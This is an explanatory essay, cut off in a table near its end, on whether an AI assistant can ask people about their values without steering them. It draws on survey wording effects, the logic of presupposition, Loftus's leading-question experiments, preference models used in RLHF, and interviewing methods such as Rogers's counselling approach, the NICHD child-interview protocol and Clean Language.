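# Can an AI system ask a neutral question about what people value?

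## What makes a question directive

A question is directive when it steers the person answering it towards particular answers. Courts restrict such questions because a lawyer can use them to coach a witness, and survey designers try to keep them out of questionnaires. The opposite term, "nondirective", comes from the psychologist Carl Rogers, who used it for a style of counselling. An AI system built to serve people's values has to find out what those values are, and it often does so by elicitation, which means asking people questions, offering them choices or interviewing them. If the asker's own assumptions shape the questions, they can also influence the answers and be mistaken for the person's values.

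Suppose a woman's father is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice this year. She could pay for help in his home, move him into hers, or look for a nursing home. She describes this to an AI assistant, which asks what matters to her. *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs* (Spruill, 2026) describes American family caregivers who already take their questions to chatbots, including a woman who asked ChatGPT how to look after her husband after his cancer diagnosis and whether it was healthy to feel angry.

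The people involved in such a decision weigh things differently. MacLeod, Veillette and colleagues (2023) point out in *Shifting the narrative from living at risk to living with risk* that most older adults want to stay at home, while health professionals planning a hospital discharge tend to put their own judgment of safety ahead of the patient's preferences. The daughter also can't simply speak for her father. In *Adult Children's Understanding of Parents' Care and Living Preferences*, McDarby, Picchiello and colleagues (2019) compared the answers of 70 adult children with those of their parents on ten questions about medical decisions and living arrangements, and on average the children's answers matched their parents' on about five. So before wording a question, the assistant has to choose whether to ask her what she wants, ask her what he wants, or suggest that she ask him.

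### Six points where assumptions enter

The assistant has to open with some topic. "How worried are you about another fall?" makes the conversation about safety, while "What does he enjoy about his days?" makes it about enjoyment. Neither question is loaded in the usual sense. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, lists choosing topics as the first step in designing a survey. For Pew's own surveys, staff choose topics by judging what will be relevant to the public, policymakers and the media. A person is much less likely to object to the absence of a question she never thought of than to a bad question she is asked.

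A question's wording can also take something for granted. "How soon does he need to be somewhere safe?" presupposes that his house is unsafe and that he has to leave it. A presupposition is a claim that must be true for a question to have any true answer; if the house is safe enough, no date is correct. A leading question steers the reply by introducing content, presupposing a disputed claim or evaluating the answer. Word choice can also steer the reply without a false presupposition. A 2005 Pew Research Center survey described the same practice in two ways. It found that 51% of respondents favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting doctors "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide".

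The question "Would you rather he had a live-in carer or a place in a nursing home?" limits the answers on offer, leaving out the option of just fitting a grab rail and giving a neighbour a key. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it; when people had to answer in their own words, 35% named it. People who heard the list could give another answer, but only 8% did, whereas 43% of those with no list gave an answer that was not among the five. This should worry anyone who designs a chat window with suggested replies above an empty text box, because the suggestions may largely determine people's answers even though they can type anything.

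The order of questions can affect the answers even when each question is neutral on its own. The assistant might ask "How many times has he fallen?" and then "Where do you think he should live?", or it might ask them in reverse. In a December 2008 Pew Research Center poll, 88% of respondents said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when they were asked right after a question about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when they were not. Order affects open questions too, because people tend to repeat in their answers what earlier closed questions brought up. Events outside the conversation can also affect an answer. The family caregivers interviewed for *Caregiver decision-making concerning involuntary treatment in dementia care at home* described a point, often just after an injury or a police intervention, when safety began to outweigh the wishes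 of the person they cared for. The daughter would probably answer differently the week before a fall than the week after it, and rewording the question would not prevent that.

A conversational system differs most from a questionnaire in its follow-ups, because it composes each question from the last answer. Suppose a woman says that she wants her father to be safe and to keep his garden. "Can you tell me more about keeping him safe?" uses only her own ideas but leaves out the garden. Ten follow-ups chosen this way could produce a detailed record in which she seems to care mostly about safety. Asking "Are you sure?" can also influence her by suggesting that her first answer was wrong.

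Finally, the assistant has to interpret the reply. It asks "What worries you most?" and she says it is the phone ringing at three in the morning. She may fear for her father, or she may be exhausted and want to sleep, and the two readings point to different care arrangements. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says the model should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and seek clarification where an ambiguity is genuine. That is sensible advice, but the model still has to judge which ambiguities are genuine, and it does so with the same assumptions that shaped the question.

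### Three senses of "non-directive"

People who disagree about whether a question can be neutral, or non-directive, often mean different things by the word. A question is non-directive in content if it assumes nothing the person might dispute. It is non-directive in effect if the person would hold and report the same values after being asked in other fair ways. It is non-directive in purpose if the asker did not choose it because it favours an answer that suits the asker's goals.

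A question can meet one of these standards and fail another. "When is he moving into the nursing home?" fails on content because it assumes that he is moving. But a daughter who promised her father long ago that he could stay would say he isn't moving however the question was worded, so it has no effect on her answer. Suppose instead that a charity with no stake in the outcome builds an assistant that asks about his falls first, because its staff copied a clinical checklist that starts with falls. She has already said that he fell twice, so the question assumes nothing she disputes, and nobody chose it for gain, but it may still bias everything she says next. This example is realistic, since MacLeod and colleagues observe that existing risk assessments often focus narrowly on specific hazards such as falls.

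A question can also fail to be neutral because of its purpose alone. A company that owns nursing homes might test twenty fair questions on its website and keep "What would happen if he fell at night?" because visitors who saw it booked more tours. The question may have no effect on the answer of a daughter who works as a nurse and has already thought through her father's care, but the company still chose it for its own benefit.

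The three standards also require different evidence. Anyone who knows what the person would dispute can check content by reading the question. Judging purpose requires knowing how the asker chose the question. Measuring effect requires a comparison, which survey researchers make by giving each wording to a random half of their sample. This shows the effect on a group but not on an individual, because one person can't be asked both wordings first. The effect also depends on which alternative wordings count as fair, so people who disagree about that will disagree about its size.

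Political philosophers draw similar distinctions about the neutrality of the state. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all hold at once, and that neutrality of effect is impossible to achieve. It also cites Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. The parallel is loose, because a state shapes its citizens over decades and an interview lasts minutes. But Raz's point applies to questions too, at least for neutrality of effect, since a question that moves answers by one percentage point is more neutral than one that moves them by ten.

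### How a machine turns answers into values

An assistant that talks to one daughter can interpret her reply informally, but a system that learns from thousands of replies needs an explicit rule for interpreting them. Value learning is the design of AI systems that infer what people want instead of pursuing a goal fixed in advance. These systems usually represent what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Nobody can observe that function directly, so the system has to infer it from the person's choices and answers. To do that, it needs a preference model, an assumed rule for how a person's values produce those choices and answers.

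The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and say which is better. Developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly, with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version.

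Every comparison in that process is a question put to a person, and somebody has to interpret the answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an annotator compared two answers to the question of who the South African president is. One was just "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer answer, but the label does not show whether that was for its accuracy, caution or length.

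The standard preference model, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, gives each option a score u and sets the probability that a person chooses A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If care at home scores 2 for the daughter and a nursing home scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that she picks care at home is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. A learning system works backward from the options people chose to find the scores that make those choices most probable.

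*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including that preferences are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), that a single number captures them, and that it makes no difference who the annotator is. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. The formula also has no term for the question's wording. Suppose a system learned from the 2005 survey on assisted dying and treated everyone who did not favour the proposal as choosing the existing law. From the 51% who favoured it under one wording, the system would infer that the proposal scores 0.04 above the existing law. From the 44% under the other wording, it would infer a score 0.24 below. The wording would change the sign of the score, but the system would attribute the change to people's values.

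Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) also changed the question deliberately, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They had people compare short clips of behaviour in tasks such as steering a vehicle past coins to a goal. Under one preference model, people favour the clip that collects more reward, while under another they favour the clip with the better decisions, given what was possible. The two models can disagree about the same pair of clips, so a single choice can support different conclusions about what the person wants. Changing only the question moved stated preferences towards the model the researchers were targeting, although the shift was statistically significant only for some models and settings. The researchers offer this as a tool for collecting cleaner data, and they aim to change how people express their reward function without changing the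 function itself. But it also means that a designer who picks the question can partly decide which preference model the data will seem to confirm.

### Where an AI system's assumptions come from

Some of what makes a question directive comes from the training text. A language model learns from human writing, and if most of what people write about ageing concerns risk, the model's first question on the subject is likely to be about a risk such as falls. Human feedback adds the annotators' habits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often short of time, and warns that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

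Developers add their own rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's published rules for its models, acknowledges that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value-laden decisions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarises one of the rules as avoiding "steering users with an agenda". In the terms above, that rule mainly concerns purpose, so a model could follow it and still ask questions that bias the answers.

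The operator, the business that builds a product on the model, can give further instructions that the user may never see. Askell and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, which they think Claude should simply follow. On a care-planning site, that instruction could remove guilt and grief from the conversation, and the daughter would have no way to notice. The task objective also matters, since an assistant completing a needs-assessment form will ask about whatever the form contains. The objective can include commercial goals. OpenAI states that it intends to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic has a commercial incentive that might affect the traits it brings out in Claude. Both companies are describing their own intentions, and OpenAI says that its production models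 do not yet fully match its rules.

### Four views and three disputes

One view is that every question about values is directive, because it selects a topic and takes something for granted. A second is that every question has some influence, but good technique can make it small enough to ignore. A third is that neutrality depends on the asker's incentives, specifically on whether the asker gains more from one answer than another. The fourth is that guidance is unavoidable, so the asker should disclose it.

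Much of the disagreement is about whether people have values before anyone asks or construct at least some of them while answering. If a value is constructed that way, there may be no earlier version for the question to distort. A second dispute is whether anyone can choose a useful question impartially, because judging a question useful already requires some idea of what is worth finding out. A third, empirical dispute is whether AI interviewers lead the people they question, and by how much.

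## The view that every question carries assumptions

Many people who doubt that a question can be neutral think its content, and not just its wording, carries assumptions. They hold that if a question assumed nothing, nobody could tell what would count as an answer, so it would not be a question at all. If this view is right, an assistant that asks someone what they value has already assumed something about their situation, however politely it asks.

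### Questions as sets of answers

One argument for this view comes from logic. In *Questions*, Hamblin (1958) aimed to treat questions as logical objects in their own right, without reducing them to statements. He proposed that knowing a question means knowing what counts as an answer to it. By 1973 he had developed this into a theory of meaning, which Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*. On this theory, the meaning of a question is the set of its possible answers. "Did he fall in March?" has two, that he fell in March and that he did not. "Who visits him?" has more, one for each person who might visit. Anyone who asks a question sets up a choice among its possible answers.

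Cross and Roelofsen point out that Hamblin gave no clear rule for what makes something a possible answer, which matters to anyone who records answers. A host who is asked "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" might say "Paul is coming" or "I don't know". Only the first is an answer under Hamblin's theory. When a daughter says "I don't know" to a question about what she wants for her father, somebody has to decide whether she has answered it. If the form stores only preferences, the record will look the same as if she had said nothing.

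The logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel defined a question's presupposition as a statement that must be true for the question to have any true answer. A question therefore presupposes a statement exactly when every direct answer entails it, so anyone can look for presuppositions by listing the direct answers and checking what they all entail.

When a daughter is asked "Have you stopped ignoring his falls?", "yes" ordinarily means that she used to ignore them and no longer does, while "no" means that she used to and still does. Both answers entail that she once ignored them. *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands* describes this as inheritance, because a question presupposes whatever its possible direct answers presuppose. If she drove to the hospital both times he fell, she has to reject the question by saying "I never ignored them." Logicians call this a corrective answer, and most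 of them, including Belnap and Steel, do not count it as a direct answer.

"Which home is safest?" sounds more reasonable. Every direct answer names one home as safer than all the others, so the question presupposes that there is a single safest home. But there may be no fact about which is safest if one home prevents more falls and another has fewer infections. The question does not presuppose that her father should move, since a family that had rejected every home on the list could still say correctly which was safest. It also does not presuppose that safety should settle the matter. But an assistant that asks it during a conversation about his future suggests both.

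"What matters to you here?" takes much less for granted. Its direct answers, such as "His garden matters to me" and "My job matters to me", share only the implication that something matters to her. The wording still involves choices. "To you" limits the question to her values and leaves out his. "Here" could mean the choice between three care arrangements or her whole life this year, including her marriage. The assistant also relies on her being able to say what matters to her. That is not a presupposition in Belnap and Steel's sense, because something could matter to her even if she couldn't name it.

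Their definition therefore gives only a weak argument against the third question. Anyone who thinks that question's content is directive needs a broader idea of what a question assumes.

### Collingwood's regress and Gadamer's horizon

The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood wrote in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) that "Every question involves a presupposition." Ketner (1973), in *An Emendation of R. G. Collingwood's Doctrine of Absolute Presuppositions*, explains the argument with an example close to Collingwood's own. An archaeologist at an excavation asks "Does this mark mean 'man'?" She supposes that the mark means something. That supposition answers an earlier question, whether the mark is part of a piece of writing, which in turn presupposes that there is writing there. If she did not suppose that the mark meant anything, her question would "not arise", in Collingwood's phrase,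 because she could say the words but would not be seriously asking anything.

The chain has to stop somewhere, and Collingwood called the stopping points absolute presuppositions, thoughts that give rise to questions but do not answer any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) describes them as principles that govern different forms of enquiry. One of Collingwood's examples was the uniformity of nature, which scientists take for granted whenever they predict the future from the past. He thought it was nonsense to ask whether an absolute presupposition is true, since people start an enquiry from it rather than reach it as a finding.

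The daughter's case has the same structure. "Which room would he like?" arises only if someone supposes that her father is moving, and whether he should move arises only if someone supposes that there is a problem with his living alone. Traced back far enough, the assistant's questions depend on something like the idea that the daughter has values of her own that explain what she says. The assistant can't test that idea by asking her what she values, because that question already relies on it.

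Ketner reads Collingwood's presupposing as a relation between an act of communication and its context, which is looser than logical entailment. This reading would cover cases that Belnap and Steel's definition leaves out, such as the suggestion in "Which home is safest?" that safety should decide the choice. But it also makes it harder to check the claim that every question carries assumptions. Ketner complains that Collingwood relied on unexplained metaphors and never fully explained how to find a given question's presupposition, beyond calling the method a kind of analysis. Without a method, two people can't settle a disagreement about the presuppositions of a question like "What matters to you here?"

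The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argues in *Truth and Method*, his study of interpretation, that a real question is open, meaning that its answer is unsettled and there is something to say on both sides. A rhetorical question only appears to be a question, because its answer is already settled. But Gadamer also thinks that openness must have limits, which he calls the question's horizon. A question points in a direction, and a reply makes sense only as an answer from that direction. A question without a horizon is "floating" until someone narrows it to a specific "this or that". If an assistant opened the conversation with "Well?", the daughter would have to guess what it was asking about, and her guess would supply the missing horizon.

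Gadamer distinguishes wrongly put questions from slanted ones. Someone who puts a question wrongly keeps a false presupposition and so closes off what the question seems to leave open. "How soon does he need to be somewhere safe?" is wrongly put if his house is safe enough. A slanted question has a genuine question behind it but points away from it. "Wouldn't he be happier with people his own age around?" may come from real uncertainty about whether the father is lonely, but neither "yes" nor "no" would settle that. Gadamer says that a slanted question has no answer, so the daughter would first have to work out what the asker wanted to know.

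Gadamer argues that a question's limits make it answerable, and that posing it properly includes stating its presuppositions so that people can see what remains open. He does not conclude that honest questioning is impossible.

### The barn that was not in the film

These arguments concern what a question takes for granted, but only an experiment can show whether that affects the person who hears it. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, ran four experiments with 490 people in total. In each, participants watched a short film and answered questions about it, and some participants were asked one or more questions that contained a presupposition. Later they answered a plain question about the thing presupposed.

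In the first experiment, the presupposition was true. The 150 students watched a car run a stop sign and cause a five-car collision. Half then answered the question "How fast was Car A going when it ran the stop sign?" For the other half, the question ended "when it turned right?" A few minutes later, 53% of the first group said they had seen a stop sign, compared with 35% of the second.

The other experiments used false presuppositions and a delay of one week. Another 150 students watched a film of a car accident and then estimated the speed of a white sports car. Half were asked how fast it was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, though the film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of that half said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the rest. In a smaller study, 40 students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then answered a question about the leader of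 "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, the first group recalled an average of 6.40 demonstrators and the second 8.85. Most students were not just repeating the number in the question, and without those who answered exactly four or twelve, the averages were still 6.67 and 8.50.

To test whether any mention of a barn would have had the same effect, Loftus showed 150 students a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage, then divided them into three groups of 50. One group answered five questions that presupposed things absent from the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Another answered direct questions about the same things, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A control group answered neither set. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions. On average, people said "yes" 29.2% of the time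 after the false presuppositions, 15.6% after the direct questions and 8.4% in the control group. The gap between the first two figures was statistically significant, but the gap between the last two was not. So the presupposition had more effect than just mentioning the object.

Loftus concluded that people add the presupposed object to their memory of the event. The answers alone do not prove this, since a student might say "yes" because she remembers that an earlier question treated the bus as real. Either explanation is a problem for an interviewer, because the question has changed what the person reports a week later.

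The effects were also limited. More than 80% of the students who read about the barn did not report seeing one, and nearly 71% of the answers after false presuppositions in the last experiment were not "yes". The films showed brief, fast events that the students had no personal reason to remember, and a daughter knows her father much better than they knew a white sports car. But she may be less sure of her priorities than of the facts, and Loftus did not test priorities.

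### What behaviour cannot reveal about values

Loftus could check her witnesses' answers against the film, but there is no such record of what a daughter values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a value-learning system cannot infer her values from her words and actions unless it also makes assumptions about her.

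They describe a person with two components. One is a reward function R, which stands for what she wants. The other is a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is a policy π, a complete account of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose, unrealistically, that the system knows π perfectly. Even this knowledge doesn't rule out any reward function, because every reward function satisfies the equation when paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Asking more questions doesn't help, because answering is also behaviour, and a complete π already includes her reply to every question anyone could ask.

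The natural response is that some of these explanations are silly and the system should prefer simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write an explanation out. They then construct three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- She wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
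- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always fails.

A program for any of these needs a description of her behaviour plus a few extra lines. A sensible explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. It is probably longer, because it must specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation makes her want the opposite and plan as if she wanted the reverse of that. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same. The program barely grows, so simplicity cannot distinguish her values from their opposite.

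Program length varies with the programming language, so the proofs assume a "reasonable" one, in which operations like reversing a sign are short. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture, and the claim about opposites does not depend on it. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture partly by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, and that even the order of questions can change how someone assesses her own values.

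They illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money, has worked out the odds and expects to win. Or perhaps she wants Bob to like her, has judged from his confidence that he holds the two cards, and is letting him win. The two explanations give her opposite goals in this hand, and she is rational in both.

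The daughter's reply can be just as ambiguous. Suppose the assistant asks "What matters to you here?" and she says "I just want him to be safe." She may put safety above everything else, in which case the assistant should look for a care home with a nurse on duty at night. Or she may care most about her father staying in his own house, but he fell on Tuesday and she can't think about anything else yet. Then the assistant should suggest a grab rail and ask again next week. Or she may be exhausted and care most about getting some of her evenings back, but believe that a good daughter talks only about her father. In that case she needs a carer who can take over some nights. Each reading combines a different ranking of her values with a different account of how she speaks, and she could say the same sentence in all three cases.

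A follow-up question doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. If the assistant asks whether she would accept some risk so that he could stay at home, and she says yes, she may have calmed down and said what she really wants, or she may have given in because the question made safety sound selfish.

To choose between the readings, the system needs an assumption about what people want, or about what counts as planning well. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and no observation of behaviour can supply it. "People mean what they say" favours the first reading, while "What people say soon after a fright is less reliable than what they say later" favours the second. A psychologist could measure how much people's answers change after a fright, but deciding which answer is the mistake takes a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's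 argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra premises.

The Bradley-Terry formula contains such an assumption, that people's mistakes are random. It is the two-option case of what Armstrong and Mindermann call noisy rationality. A daughter whose answers all lean towards safety because of Tuesday's fall is not making random mistakes, so someone using the formula would misinterpret the lean, just as they would misinterpret the effects of wording.

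### How far the argument goes

Every argument so far supports the claim that anyone who asks a question must assume something. But a question is directive in content only if it assumes something the person might dispute, and it doesn't follow that every question does. "What matters to you here?" presupposes that something matters to her, which a woman who has just described her father's falls won't deny. "Did he fall in March?" presupposes even less, because "yes" and "no" cover nearly every possibility.

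It is more useful to ask what this daughter, given her beliefs, would object to than what anybody could conceivably dispute. By that standard, "Have you stopped ignoring his falls?" fails and "What matters to you here?" probably passes. Someone defending the view could count every conceivable objection, including a philosopher's denial that anyone has values at all, but then no question would pass and this broader standard would be useless for comparing questions.

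The same distinction applies to the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice. They also note that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, which they take as evidence that people share normative assumptions. "She does not secretly want her father to fall" is one such assumption, and a daughter is unlikely to object if an assistant makes it. The contested assumptions are more specific, such as whether to trust what she says this week or what she said last month.

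Presuppositions also differ in strength, and an asker can often weaken them. "When is he moving?" assumes that he is moving, while "Is he moving?" leaves that open. Collingwood himself noted that people can reason from suppositions they believe to be false, so "If he did move, what would he miss?" asks someone to imagine a move without claiming that he will move. An asker can also turn a presupposition into a question. "Does he still enjoy his garden?" presupposes that he has a garden, but "Does he have a garden, and does he still enjoy it?" does not. Linguists have found that presuppositions inside a yes-or-no question sometimes disappear, and Enguehard's *Explaining presupposition projection in (coordinations of) polar questions* shows that presuppositions in linked questions follow the same pattern as those in linked statements.

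Finally, a question's presupposition doesn't determine the answer, because the person being asked can reject it. The daughter can say "I never ignored them" or "He isn't moving", and a conversational assistant, unlike a printed form, can then drop the assumption and continue.

This defence works only if she notices the assumption. Loftus put her key questions among 40 others to make the students less likely to notice the false presuppositions. She described presuppositions as a way to introduce information without drawing attention to it. The psychologist David Dodd, summarising research of this kind, wrote that listeners will probably treat a presupposition as fact when it might be true and they cannot check it. Many claims about a person's own values fit that description. Suppose the assistant asks, "When did you start feeling guilty about him?" If she has been feeling something unpleasant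 and hasn't decided what to call it, she can't look up whether it is guilt, and she may just answer "Since Christmas."

Other assumptions, such as the choice of topic, are even harder to challenge because they never appear in a question. The normative assumption is harder still to see, since the system applies it after she has replied. When she answers "What matters to you here?" by saying that she wants him to be safe, she has no chance to object to the system recording a preference for nursing homes.

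The argument against neutral AI questioning is stronger when it identifies assumptions that a person could reasonably dispute but has no opportunity to than when it claims only that every question presupposes something. Even the stronger argument doesn't show that the asker can do nothing about those assumptions. In a passage reproduced in *Excerpts from Gadamer*, Gadamer says that understanding a text requires neither neutrality nor the "extinction of one's self", and that what matters is being aware of one's own bias. An interviewer who knows that she tends to think of old age as a series of risks can make a point of asking about pleasures such as gardening. But Gadamer doubted that anyone could turn this awareness into a technique. He wrote that there is no method of learning to ask questions, and that the art of asking them belongs to people who already want to know.

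## The view that good technique can keep the asker's assumptions out

Gadamer doubted that anyone could learn to ask questions by following a method, but counsellors, survey researchers and police interviewers have all tried to write one down. Most of them accept that every question carries some assumption, but argue that questions differ greatly in how far they steer people and that interviewers can be trained to ask the ones that steer least. A daughter choosing between three care arrangements only needs a question whose influence is too small to change which one she prefers.

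### Rogers's nondirective interview

Carl Rogers developed his method in counselling and then recommended it to sociologists in *The Nondirective Method as a Technique for Social Research* (1945). He argued that an interviewer who gives no advice and passes no judgment can uncover attitudes that direct questioning tends to miss.

The interviewer lets the person choose where to begin and listens for the feeling in what she says. He restates that feeling in different words, without approving of it or explaining it. She confirms or corrects him and continues. Suppose the daughter says, "I keep telling myself he could have our spare room, and then I can't sleep." A Rogerian interviewer might answer, "You feel you ought to offer it, and something about that frightens you." If she says, "It isn't fright. I'd just never get an evening to myself again," he has learned something he would not have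 thought to ask about.

Rogers also thought that other people could learn to do this. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psych Today*, he interviewed gunners returning from battle missions during the Second World War and developed a programme to train others to counsel returning veterans. Lee (2011), in *The most important technique*, traces how sociologists adopted nondirective interviewing from therapeutic work in the 1940s and how it later fell out of favour.

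The weak point is where the interviewer rephrases the feeling. "Frightens" was the interviewer's word, and a daughter less sure of herself might have accepted it. He could avoid the risk by repeating only what she said, but Rogers later recalled his shock at the caricature of a nondirective therapist as someone who just repeats the client's last words. Rogers wanted the interviewer to understand the person, which requires some judgment about what she means.

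### Neutral probes in surveys

Survey researchers need thousands of comparable answers, so they leave much less to the interviewer's judgment. Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione set out the usual rules in *Standardized Survey Interviewing* (1990). The interviewer reads each question exactly as written, records the answer without interpreting it and shows no opinion of it. When an answer is incomplete, she may use only neutral probes, which are prompts that favour no particular answer, such as repeating the question or saying "How do you mean?", "Tell me more about that" or "Anything else?"

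Suppose an interviewer asks a woman, "How often does your father need help with bathing: every day, some days or never?" and she says, "Oh, he manages." The interviewer must not say, "So, never?", because that suggests an answer. The interviewer repeats the question with all three options. If the woman asks what counts as help, a strictly standardised interviewer says, "Whatever it means to you."

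These rules stop interviewers from adding their own assumptions, but they don't remove assumptions already in the questionnaire. Even if every interviewer had read Pew's "committing suicide" wording exactly as written, every respondent would still have heard that phrase.

In practice, interviewers also depart from strict standardisation. Conrad and Schober (2000) report that they did so 20% of the time on average in a small sample at one organisation, and between 4% and 36% of the time at another, depending on the question. Interviewers may therefore depart from the script most often on the questions that people find hardest to answer as written.

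### Open invitations to children

The best evidence that technique can reduce leading questions comes from interviews with children who may have been abused. These children are often the only witnesses, and cases have collapsed because adults questioned them badly. *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2007) describes and evaluates a protocol that researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) wrote for these interviews.

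The interviewer first explains that the child can say "I don't know" or correct her. The child then practises by describing a recent neutral event, such as a birthday, in detail. When the conversation reaches the matter under investigation, the interviewer begins with an open invitation, "Tell me everything that happened," and follows it with "Then what happened?" Next she uses cued invitations, which take up something the child has said, such as "You mentioned a car. Tell me everything about that." She asks about specific details, with questions such as "What colour was the car?", only after she has exhausted these invitations. Yes-or-no questions about things the child has not mentioned come last, and she uses them only if crucial facts are still missing. The protocol's designers strongly discourage suggestive questions, which assume something the child has not said or show which answer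 the interviewer expects.

Lamb and colleagues report that replies to open invitations typically contain three to five times as much information as replies to more focused prompts. In field studies in four countries, interviewers using the protocol asked at least three times as many open-ended questions as without it, and about half as many yes-or-no, forced-choice and suggestive ones. Preschoolers gave about half of their relevant details, and made more than 80% of first disclosures, in response to free-recall prompts. *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations* found that preschoolers gave event-specific information in nearly 70% of replies to general invitations and 83% of replies to cued ones.

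A long answer can still be wrong, but investigators seldom know what happened, so most evidence on accuracy comes from laboratory studies, where researchers can compare a child's account with an event they observed. Open prompts produced more accurate details in those studies and in the few field studies where researchers could check. Lamb and colleagues suggest that an open prompt makes a child search her memory, while a focused one often lets her pick from options the adult has supplied.

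Getting adults to follow the advice was harder. Even after extensive training, interviewers in several countries rarely asked open questions, though they often believed they did. In *The Effects of Intensive Training and Ongoing Supervision* (2002), Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues trained 21 experienced interviewers in four different ways and compared 96 of their later interviews with 96 matched interviews from before the training. Only the interviewers who used the full protocol and kept attending workshops clearly improved. In a related study, interviewers asked fewer open questions in the six months after close supervision ended.

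With continued monitoring, differences between interviewers can become very small. In *Preserving the Past*, three trained interviewers used the protocol with children who had intellectual disabilities, and the researchers regularly reviewed their work. The amount that children reported did not differ detectably by interviewer (F = 0.06, where chance alone would tend to produce a value near 1). This supports the practitioners' case, although the comparison covered only how much the children said, not what they said.

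The protocol did not remove leading altogether, since about a quarter of the details still came from yes-or-no, forced-choice or suggestive questions. More than a third of suspected victims disclose nothing in formal interviews, including some children shown by other evidence to have been abused, so people answering an open invitation may leave out what they find hardest to say. These children are also recalling events, whereas a daughter may have no ranking of her values to recall.

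### Questions made from the person's own words

Clean Language limits the interviewer's vocabulary more than the protocol does. The psychotherapist David Grove devised it in the 1980s, and researchers later adapted it for interviews. The interviewer takes a word or phrase the person has used and puts it into one of a small set of questions, which add only very general ideas such as kind, place and time. If the daughter says "I feel as if I'm on call," the interviewer asks, "And what kind of on call is that?" or "And is there anything else about that on call?" The grammar is odd because the interviewer keeps the daughter's exact words. The daughter might answer that she is like a firefighter with her boots by the door, or like a doctor whom everybody phones. If the interviewer had asked "Is that stressful?", she would probably have said yes without offering either comparison.

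Interviewers introduce metaphors without noticing. If one tells the daughter, "That's a heavy load to carry," the interviewer has described her situation as a load, and it would be natural to talk about putting it down. Lawley (2017), in *Clean Language Interviewing*, complains that researchers have written very little about the effect of interviewers' own metaphors, although interviewing is probably the most common way to collect qualitative data.

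The method also depends on small changes in grammar. In *Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions*, Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey (2022) point out that "What did you do then?" presupposes that the person did something, while "And then what happened?" presupposes only that something happened. The considerate-sounding question "How did that make you feel?" implies that an event caused a feeling. They also reject the textbook advice that open questions are safe and closed ones are not, and they count the closed question "Is there anything else about that?" as clean.

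### Rating how far a question leads

An interviewer's good intentions are hard to check, so Cairns-Lee and colleagues use a cleanness rating, which sorts everything the interviewer says into six categories. In the examples below, the daughter has just said, "He's fallen twice this year, and I lie awake."

| Category | What the interviewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classically clean | Puts her words into a standard clean question | "And is there anything else about 'I lie awake'?" |
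| Clean repeat | Repeats her words accurately and asks nothing | "He's fallen twice this year, and you lie awake." |
| Contextually clean | Introduces the interview topic with little extra content, or stays within the logic of her account | "When did he fall?" |
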